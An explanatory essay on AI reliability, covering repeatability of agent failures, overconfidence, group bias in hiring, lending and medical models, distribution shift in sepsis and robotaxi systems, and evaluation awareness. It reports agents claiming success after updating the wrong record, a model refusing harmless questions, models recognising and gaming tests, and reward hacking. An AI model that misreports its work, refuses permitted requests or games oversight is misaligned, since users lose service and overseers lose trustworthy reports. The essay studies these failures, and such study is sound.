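Rabanser and colleagues think developers could make agents reliable by improving accuracy alone only if that accuracy became perfect. A perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully state 100% confidence every time. They think agents will not reach perfect accuracy on realistic tasks in the foreseeable future. Until then, it matters to an owner whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time.

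In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate to do high-stakes work without human review, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. Over 1,000 independent runs, an agent with a 99.9% success rate has only a 37% chance of avoiding any failure, compared with 99% for an agent at 99.999%. Such rates are also hard to verify. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time, so five straight successes are weak evidence of a higher success rate. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

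They also admit that slow progress could still be fast enough. If reliability kept rising at a steady rate, agents would be fully reliable in three years. But they expect progress to get harder, with the step from 99% to 99.9% taking about as much work as the step from 90% to 99%.

Their newest models date from spring 2026, and later tests give the objection more support. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that differ only in details such as names or layout. They put each question to each model six times, then calculated how often the model would answer a question correctly four times out of four, and how often it would do so for all four questions in a family, which takes 16 correct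 answers.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

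On these questions, more capable models are more dependable. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time is 31 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and less than half a point for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has almost no erratic failures. Progress between versions was also quick, with Fable 5.2 passing 24 percentage points more of the families than Fable 5.1. But Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon did better than its flagship, Carbon, and Opus 5.5 fell behind the cheaper Sonnet 5.5, largely because Opus refused to answer some harmless questions.

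However, newer models may look better on this test partly because its questions targeted the weaknesses of older ones. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had failed. The questions were also short and the models had no tools, whereas longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once over repeated runs, but only 12 of them every time.

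Difficult conditions can also undo much of a strong model's advantage. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared agents on clean tasks and on the same tasks with hazards added. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, nearly twice the drop of the five weakest. This casts further doubt on the high robustness scores in the Princeton study. Most of the loss came from tasks that the agents could no longer complete on any attempt, so retrying would not have helped.

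### Can anyone tell in advance which runs will fail?

The consistent agent, which always fails the same ten tasks, is easy to manage only if its owner can tell which tasks those are. Kelly and colleagues found that this may be difficult. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, 61% to 85% of the time it failed on just one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, although a manual check had found no ambiguity in it. A company could test an agent on three typical requests, see it succeed every time, and still have no warning that it would fail on a similar fourth one.

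The other option is for the agent to warn its owner, but models' confidence is still a poor guide, particularly when the work is hard. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average confidence of 88% for answers that were right 79% of the time, and overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. The problem is worse on long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through a task stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, their confidence had dropped to 65%, still about twice the success rate.

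Training can improve these warnings. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. In text-based simulated environments, a small model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail and completed as many tasks as before. It did not learn to tell which attempts at a given task would fail. Such an agent could help its owner decide which jobs to give to a person, but it would not notice that a refund it normally handles well had gone wrong this time.

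Somebody has to check the result to catch that kind of failure. In Li and colleagues' business tasks, many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, and some agents reported success after updating the wrong record. A reviewer could have found the mistake by comparing the customer's account with the refund policy, but not by reading the agent's closing message.

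## When is unequal treatment of groups the main risk?

A reviewer who checks each refund against the policy can catch a wrong one, but would probably never notice that an AI agent refuses slightly more requests from customers with Hispanic names, because each refusal looks defensible on its own. This kind of bias becomes visible only when someone compares outcomes between groups across many cases.

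### How group bias arises

Skewed training data is the best-known cause of unequal treatment. The model in the skin-cancer scenario, for example, was trained on few photographs of dark skin, so it has little basis for recognising melanoma on it.

Biased labels are hard to spot. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it may itself be unfair. Programs that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime rely on arrests, because nobody has a list of all crimes. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the program will overstate that group's risk. Testing it against later arrests won't expose the mistake, since the test data have the same bias.

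A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes an example that affected millions of patients. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients tend to receive less care than equally sick White patients, so they cost less.

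Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that, at the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black people made up 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected automatically, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. The algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The bias arose because cost was a poor stand-in for health, not because anyone was gaming the figure. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined costs with chronic conditions, the bias fell by 86% on one measure.

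The same information can mean different things for different groups. COMPAS is a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, compared its scores in Broward County, Florida, with what people did over the next two years. Among defendants rated high-risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who read a high score the same way for both sexes would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it.

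A high average score can hide unequal treatment of groups. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a system's users. If the system is right 97% of the time for everyone else and only 77% of the time for that group, it is still right 95% of the time overall.

### How to test for it

A program that labels some people high-risk has equal error rates if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same across groups. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it labelled high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it labelled low-risk. The program has equal predictive value if the same share of people labelled high-risk go on to reoffend in every group, so that the label means the same thing whoever receives it.

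In employment, US regulators compare groups' selection rates. If a test passes 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. This "four-fifths rule" does not account for applicants' qualifications, and its result depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. An employer that accepts 96% of one group and 80% of another has an acceptable ratio of 0.83, but it rejects the second group five times as often.

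The result also depends on which decisions go into the ratio. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses records of 4 million job applications from the vendor pymetrics, whose models scored people on how they played online games. Between 2018 and 2022, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which comfortably passes the test. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and 10.6% of the positions failed it for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

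The other common test is an audit that changes only a name or another group marker in a case. Economists have long done this by sending employers matched job applications. Language models make such audits much easier, because a researcher can show a model both versions of a case without the first affecting its answer to the second. However, these audits miss some kinds of bias. An audit like this would probably have found no bias in the health-cost algorithm, because changing a patient's name does not change what their past care cost.

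### Why two of the tests conflict

A program usually cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive value if the groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of them actually reoffend. Chouldechova (2017) explains why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If p is a group's base rate, and the detection rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels high-risk, then:

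false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × detection rate

Suppose a program has a predictive value of 0.6 and a detection rate of 0.7 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, it detects 350 of the 500 reoffenders. Since 60% of its high-risk labels are right, it labels about 583 people high-risk, including 233 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.47. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, it detects 210 of the 300 reoffenders and labels 350 people high-risk, including 140 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.20.

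The program's owner could lower the false positive rate in the first group to 0.20 by labelling fewer people. But if the predictive value stayed at 0.6, the program would detect only 30% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 70% in the other group. Perfect predictions would remove the conflict, but nobody can predict crime perfectly.

COMPAS became the best-known example of this in 2016. ProPublica counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk" and found these results:

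| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| All predictions that were correct | 64% | 67% |
| "Higher risk" labels that were correct | 63% | 59% |
| Non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe replied that the program was unbiased because a "higher risk" label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. ProPublica answered that the program looks very different to a defendant it has wrongly classified as a future criminal. Both sides' figures were correct. With the same predictive value (61%) and detection rate (63%) in both groups, the equation would still have given false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants, so most of the gap follows from the groups' different base rates.

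The base rates are uncertain too, because they count arrests, not crimes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found an error in how ProPublica built its dataset. Correcting it lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changed the false positive rates. A court can't decide from statistics alone whether to care more about equal error rates or equal predictive value, because that depends on what the court does to people labelled high-risk.

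### What audits of language models find

COMPAS and the health-cost algorithm each did one narrow job. An employer, bank or hospital can now ask a general language model the same kind of question. Researchers have published many audits of how these models answer, and the findings are mixed.

When only the applicant's name changes, newer models mostly show little bias or favour the groups that human employers have disfavoured. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) copied the design of a large field experiment in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which US companies contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points. It gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points, almost the same gap as the human employers. Every later model either had no significant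 racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found even less unequal treatment in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as any group difference they measured. When they planted artificial biases in some of the data to test their method, it reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so the models may still have slight biases.

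Another problem is that models recognise these audits, and might treat people equally only when they do. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same profile under four different names and asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers also disguised some audits by mixing candidates of different quality. The models rarely identified these as tests, and the researchers still found no significant bias.

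More realistic instructions can bring bias back. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports gaps of up to 12% in interview rates when the instructions included details such as a company's description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates, and telling the models to avoid bias did not solve the problem. These gaps are the reverse of the historical ones, but they are still group bias, and a rejected White man could fairly complain about them.

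A model that favours women in one decision may favour men in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The five included DeepSeek and Llama models, and Gao and colleagues had found that models from both families favoured women for interviews. Part of the salary gap came from wording, since the male versions used phrases such as "technical lead" and the female versions "people manager". Where the name, title and pronouns had a measurable effect of their own, they explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

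The largest gaps appear when researchers change something other than a name. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model saw every application twice, once with its real neighbourhood and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from White ones. Two other models also had clear gaps. The fourth, from Mistral, made almost the same decisions for both versions but listed more reasons for refusing applications from minority neighbourhoods, which would give those applicants more to fix before they could reapply. All four models were small, and the prompt stated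 the neighbourhood's minority share outright, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

The results of medical audits also conflict. Researchers at Mount Sinai gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as rich. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups.

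In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models on pain treatment and got a very different result. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was significant after correction, and the models rated patients' pain almost identically across these groups. The evidence on opioids is weaker because their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model made far more difference than race or sex. The same White male patients received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

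The two medical audits may disagree because they varied different patient characteristics. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, which developers have probably tested most, while the Mount Sinai team also varied income, housing and sexual orientation.

### The Workday case

All of these audits use invented decisions. The most important legal test of AI bias in real hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a company whose software screens applicants for thousands of employers. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that the software had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*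 reports that in June 2026 a federal judge also let claims under California law go ahead.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

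The case also shows how hard it is for applicants to detect bias. In its defence, Workday points out that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. Both facts also mean that neither the applicants nor their expert could easily have found age bias if it existed.

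### When one model makes many similar decisions

Some researchers worry most about group bias when one model judges a large share of the people who want a job, a loan or medical care. A gap of two percentage points in interview rates adds up to 20,000 lost interviews over a million applications from the disadvantaged group. Such a gap is also very hard to detect. If employers contact about 24% of applicants, a researcher needs roughly 7,000 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. No applicant sends that many applications, and few employers receive enough for one job.

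The errors are also correlated, since a widely used model has the same flaws at every company. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that more than one employer used. Even when the vendor's models differed between positions, 10% of people who applied for four positions were recommended for none. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%.

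Not all of this excess is error, since some applicants may really suit fewer jobs. Bommasani and colleagues contrast pymetrics with the American field experiment, where rejections by different companies looked independent. But that experiment used résumés designed to be equally attractive, so there were no weaker candidates for every company to reject. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of the correlation comes from sharing a vendor.

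Switching to another developer's model may not help much either. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from ten developers to choose between two candidates for the same job. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. Independent, random choices would have excluded about 1% of candidates. The models' early versions excluded 5.6%, and this rose to 17.3% after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well.

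Most of this increase came from agreement about skills and experience, which an employer would want. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The final versions excluded 20.1% of candidates over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35, although the candidates differed only in graduation date. A company that tested only one of these models would find its age bias, but would not learn that older applicants would face the same bias almost everywhere else they applied.

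The claim that group bias is the main risk is therefore convincing for mass screening, where people are refused jobs or homes and nobody checks the results by group. Recruiters who just follow the recommendation do not reduce the bias. The claim is much weaker for a coding agent, which makes few decisions about people, or for a system that could cause a single catastrophic accident. Even in screening, the evidence gives more reason to worry about age, neighbourhood and badly chosen targets than about the names that most audits test.

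### Compared with human decisions

People are biased too, so an employer that rejects a slightly biased model may end up relying on a more biased recruiter. Human lenders refuse 16.6% of Black applicants for ordinary home loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants, and Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which disparities remained after adjusting for income, credit score and debt. Young and Matthews describe a study of White medical students and junior doctors, half of whom believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ. The half who believed them gave lower ratings to the pain of a Black patient.

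This is a good argument against demanding that AI be perfectly fair. A model is also easier to test and correct than a workforce. A tester can give a model the same 24,000 applications twice under different names, which nobody can do with a recruiter. Fixing the health-cost algorithm did not require changing the minds of thousands of doctors.

But a model that is less biased on average than the recruiters it replaces can still shut more people out entirely. Suppose that each of ten employers independently has a 20% chance of refusing to consider a given applicant over 50. The chance that all ten refuse is about one in ten million. If they all switch to one model that unfairly rejects 10% of applicants over 50, the average bias halves, but one in ten of these applicants now has no chance at any of the ten employers. An employer that compared the model only with its own recruiters would see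 the drop in bias but not this harm.

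## What happens when conditions differ from those tested?

An employer that tests a hiring model on last year's applicants learns how the model would have treated those people. The test may be a poor guide to this year if the jobs have changed or different people are applying. This gap between the conditions of training and testing and the conditions of use is called distribution shift. The model's results can get worse without any change to the software, so its owner gets no error message.

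### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a model predicts an outcome y, such as whether a hospital patient will fall, from inputs x, such as age and medication. P(x) describes how common each kind of input is, and P(y) how common each outcome is. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of shift by which probabilities change:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | P(x) | P(y given x) |
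| Changed base rates (label shift) | P(y) | P(x given y) |
| Changed relation (concept shift) | P(y given x) | possibly P(x) |

Inputs change when a hospital trains a fall-prediction model mostly on patients under 70 and then uses it on a ward for people over 85. An 88-year-old on sleeping pills is as likely to fall as before, but the model had few such patients to learn from. Base rates change when a clinic uses a flu detector in both January and July. Flu causes the same symptoms all year, but far fewer people with a cough have it in summer. The relation between inputs and correct answers changes when a company trains software to approve expense claims and then cuts the meal limit from £50 to £30. A claim for a £40 dinner looks the same as last month's, but the software should now reject it.

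Models can fail when inputs change because they only approximate P(y given x), and some of what they learn holds only in the training data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested a model trained on X-rays from two institutions. About 34% of the patients at one had pneumonia, compared with 1% at the other. Software could identify which institution an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so a model could score well partly by recognising the hospital. The model's AUC fell from 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions to 0.82 at a third.

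### What a lower base rate does to an alarm

Changed base rates can make a detector much less useful even if it works exactly as well as before. Take a detector with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90% of people who have a disease, and 90% specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of those who don't. The share of its alarms that are right is:

predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

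Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. In a specialist clinic where it is 20%, 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill. The detector raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so about 69% of its alarms are right. In a general practice where prevalence is 2%, 20 of every 1,000 patients are ill. The same detector raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones there, so only about 16% of its alarms are right.

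To get back to 69% in the general practice, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.2%. A doctor who knows the new prevalence can at least interpret an alarm correctly. An alarm from this detector always multiplies the odds of disease by nine (90% ÷ 10%), from 1:4 to 9:4 at the clinic and from 1:49 to 9:49 at the practice. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may get worse too, because people in general practice often have milder disease that is harder to detect.

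### The Epic sepsis model and later hospital studies

Hundreds of hospitals bought a sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells software for patient records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, a base rate of 7%. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of these alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, so for most of the others the alert added little to what doctors already suspected.

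Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A lower base rate can't explain the drop, because the AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. Distribution shift may not explain all of it, because Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis while the Michigan team used clinical criteria, so the two figures partly measure different things. In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

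Some medical AI works well at new sites. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a Google program that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. Clinics at 45 sites had used it to screen more than 600,000 people, and eye specialists regraded the images of about 1% of them. The program had detected 97% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96% of the other patients. However, Google had trained an early version partly on images from Indian eye hospitals, so these sites may have differed less from the program's training data than Michigan did from the data used to train Epic's model.

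The result was more mixed for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model's performance could drop when it moved between community and academic hospitals, and when the COVID-19 pandemic began. A hospital can't assume that a model that worked at a nearby hospital will also work there, or that it will keep working over time.

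### Robotaxis and closed freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says the software "may allow the vehicle to enter a closed freeway construction zone". Construction zones change the software's inputs, because their signs, cones and lanes differ from those on most of the road.

According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones scheduled in advance in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and by 29 June it had updated the software on every driverless vehicle.

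Unfamiliar inputs may be only part of the explanation. According to the report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid something else would have identified the situation correctly and still made a bad decision. The update addressed both problems and also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone.

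The problem continued after the June update. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three more cars had entered construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One recall covered closed freeway lanes, and the other covered cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes. We can't tell whether the cars did worse than human drivers because we don't know how many closures the cars handled correctly.

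### Has broad training solved the problem?

Broad training has made general models much less sensitive to changed inputs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example. It compares two image-recognition models that both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. One was trained on ImageNet itself, and the other, CLIP, on 400 million images and captions from the internet. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the first model scored 25.2% and CLIP scored 60.2%.

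But CLIP classified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a very simple model trained on that task, because its training data contained almost no similar images. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP had mostly avoided the problem by training on so much varied data that few inputs were unfamiliar. Today's models have trained on far more data, so fewer everyday requests are new to them. Handling truly new inputs is a different ability, which broad training data alone does not guarantee.

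Even leading agents still lose accuracy when a user rewords a question or a familiar task contains unexpected hazards. Broad training also doesn't stop base rates from changing. A general model that screens for a rare disease will raise mostly false alarms unless its specificity is extremely high, however much medical text it was trained on.

More old data can't fix a changed relation either, because all of it reflects the old one. A model can still give the right answer if someone supplies the current rule. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that instead retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. The technician follows it, and no single component appears to have failed.

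General models perform best when a request resembles something in their enormous training data. The problem persists where conditions are local or new, or where a machine acts in the physical world, as robotaxis do. It also persists in narrow models that were trained at a few hospitals and are still in use. Arnold and Toner warn that models from 2020 could stay in service for decades, as programs in COBOL, a language from 1960, have at airlines and stock exchanges.

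### A test is a special condition too

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Developers use the term "evaluation awareness" for signs that a model recognises a test, such as writing in its reasoning that a situation looks artificial. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, comments that the earlier model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without writing it down, and expects tests to become more misleading over time.

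A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore separates "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from "oversight gaming". In oversight gaming, the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. OpenAI counts metagaming only when it appears in the model's written reasoning, so a low count could mean that the model rarely thinks about tests or that it rarely writes such thoughts down.

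*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations with real users. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of the obvious worry that models behave well in tests and badly in use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

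Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. But telling them what the test measured changed their success rates substantially, and a correct description moved the rates in the opposite direction from a false one. A model's guess about what the examiner wants may therefore matter more than whether it recognises a test.

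The tests made these models look less safe than they were in use, which is good news about their average behaviour. It is weaker evidence about rare, serious misconduct, because such misconduct barely affects an average and the researchers could count it only if they recognised it in the records. A test that overstates risk can also mislead a developer about which of two models is safer.

Some tests deliberately differ from normal use. OpenAI built one set from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average use. Such a test helps find weaknesses, but a buyer who wants to know how often the model will fail needs the error rate on a representative sample of ordinary requests.

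### How to look for a shift, and what each method misses

Pan and colleagues recommend starting with an "operational envelope", a written statement of the users, inputs, tools and conditions a system is meant for. Evidence about its reliability then holds only within that envelope. Without that statement, nobody can say whether a hospital in another city or a road with traffic cones counts as a new condition.

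Validation at new sites means running the finished model on data from places not used to develop it, as Wong and colleagues did in Michigan. This is a good way to expose shortcuts like recognising the hospital, but the result applies only to those places at that time. Small tests are also imprecise when the outcome is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, a test on 1,000 patients includes only about 20 who are ill. If the detector finds 18 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

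In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides its output from the staff. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe one in *The silent trial*, for a model that looks for blocked kidneys in babies' ultrasound scans. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, no better than guessing. They traced the drop to differences in the babies' ages, which kidney was blocked, and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

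A silent trial can't show what happens once doctors see the output. They may ignore the alerts, or act on them and change the outcomes. If doctors treat a patient early because of a sepsis alert, and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will look false in the records. The model's success has then changed the relation between its inputs and the outcome.

**Detection of unfamiliar inputs.** A second program measures how much each new case differs from the training data and sends unusual ones to a person. It can catch changed inputs, such as an X-ray from a new type of scanner. It will usually miss changed base rates and changed relations, because each case looks ordinary on its own. The £40 dinner from earlier, for example, is a normal expense claim. A broken sensor can also produce normal-looking data. In one of Arnold and Toner's fictional scenarios, a windstorm disrupts the sensors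 at a chemical plant, the control system keeps reading "safe", and chlorine escapes through the open vents.

Detection also helps only if the system then responds correctly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this fault. While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

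**Drift monitoring.** Drift is distribution shift that develops over time. Owners can look for it by comparing recent inputs and outputs with earlier ones, even before anyone knows the true outcomes. The disease detector flags 26% of patients when prevalence is 20%, but only 11.6% when prevalence is 2%. Its owner would notice the drop and could calculate the new prevalence from it, as long as sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same.

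A monitor that compares only inputs and outputs can't detect a change in how inputs relate to true outcomes if the inputs and outputs themselves stay the same. To detect this, the owner needs the true outcomes, which may take months to arrive or depend on somebody checking. Monitoring also produces false alarms, because many differences between old and new data are harmless. Pan and colleagues point out that standard statistical methods may fail because successive observations are not independent.

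**Repeated testing after release.** Pan and colleagues say that evidence can become outdated when the model, its sources of information or its tools change, so owners should retest whatever the change affects. Rerunning the old tests shows whether the system can still do what it did before, but it doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to include, so owners also need reports of what goes wrong in use.

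Incident reports are hard to interpret without knowing how often the situation arises. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses. Eleven months later, NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix had worked, as The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports. Most of the known incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said that all the affected cars had the new software. That could mean the fix failed, but the cars may also have met far more school buses in the following year than before it. To tell whether the risk fell, NHTSA would need the number of stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

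## What happens when a system meets the target and misses the point?

A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus may have failed to recognise it. Other AI systems fail in familiar conditions because they have learned to score well on a measure that only partly matches what people want. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking when the measure is a training reward or test score.

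### How the gap opens

Suppose a company wants software that charges its customers correctly. No computer can score that directly, so the developers choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in, such as the number of tests the software passes. They then optimise, trying many versions and keeping whatever raises the score. Early on, this usually improves the software too, since the easiest way to pass more tests is to write better code. Later, the real improvements run out, and more of each gain in the score comes from changes that don't improve the software.

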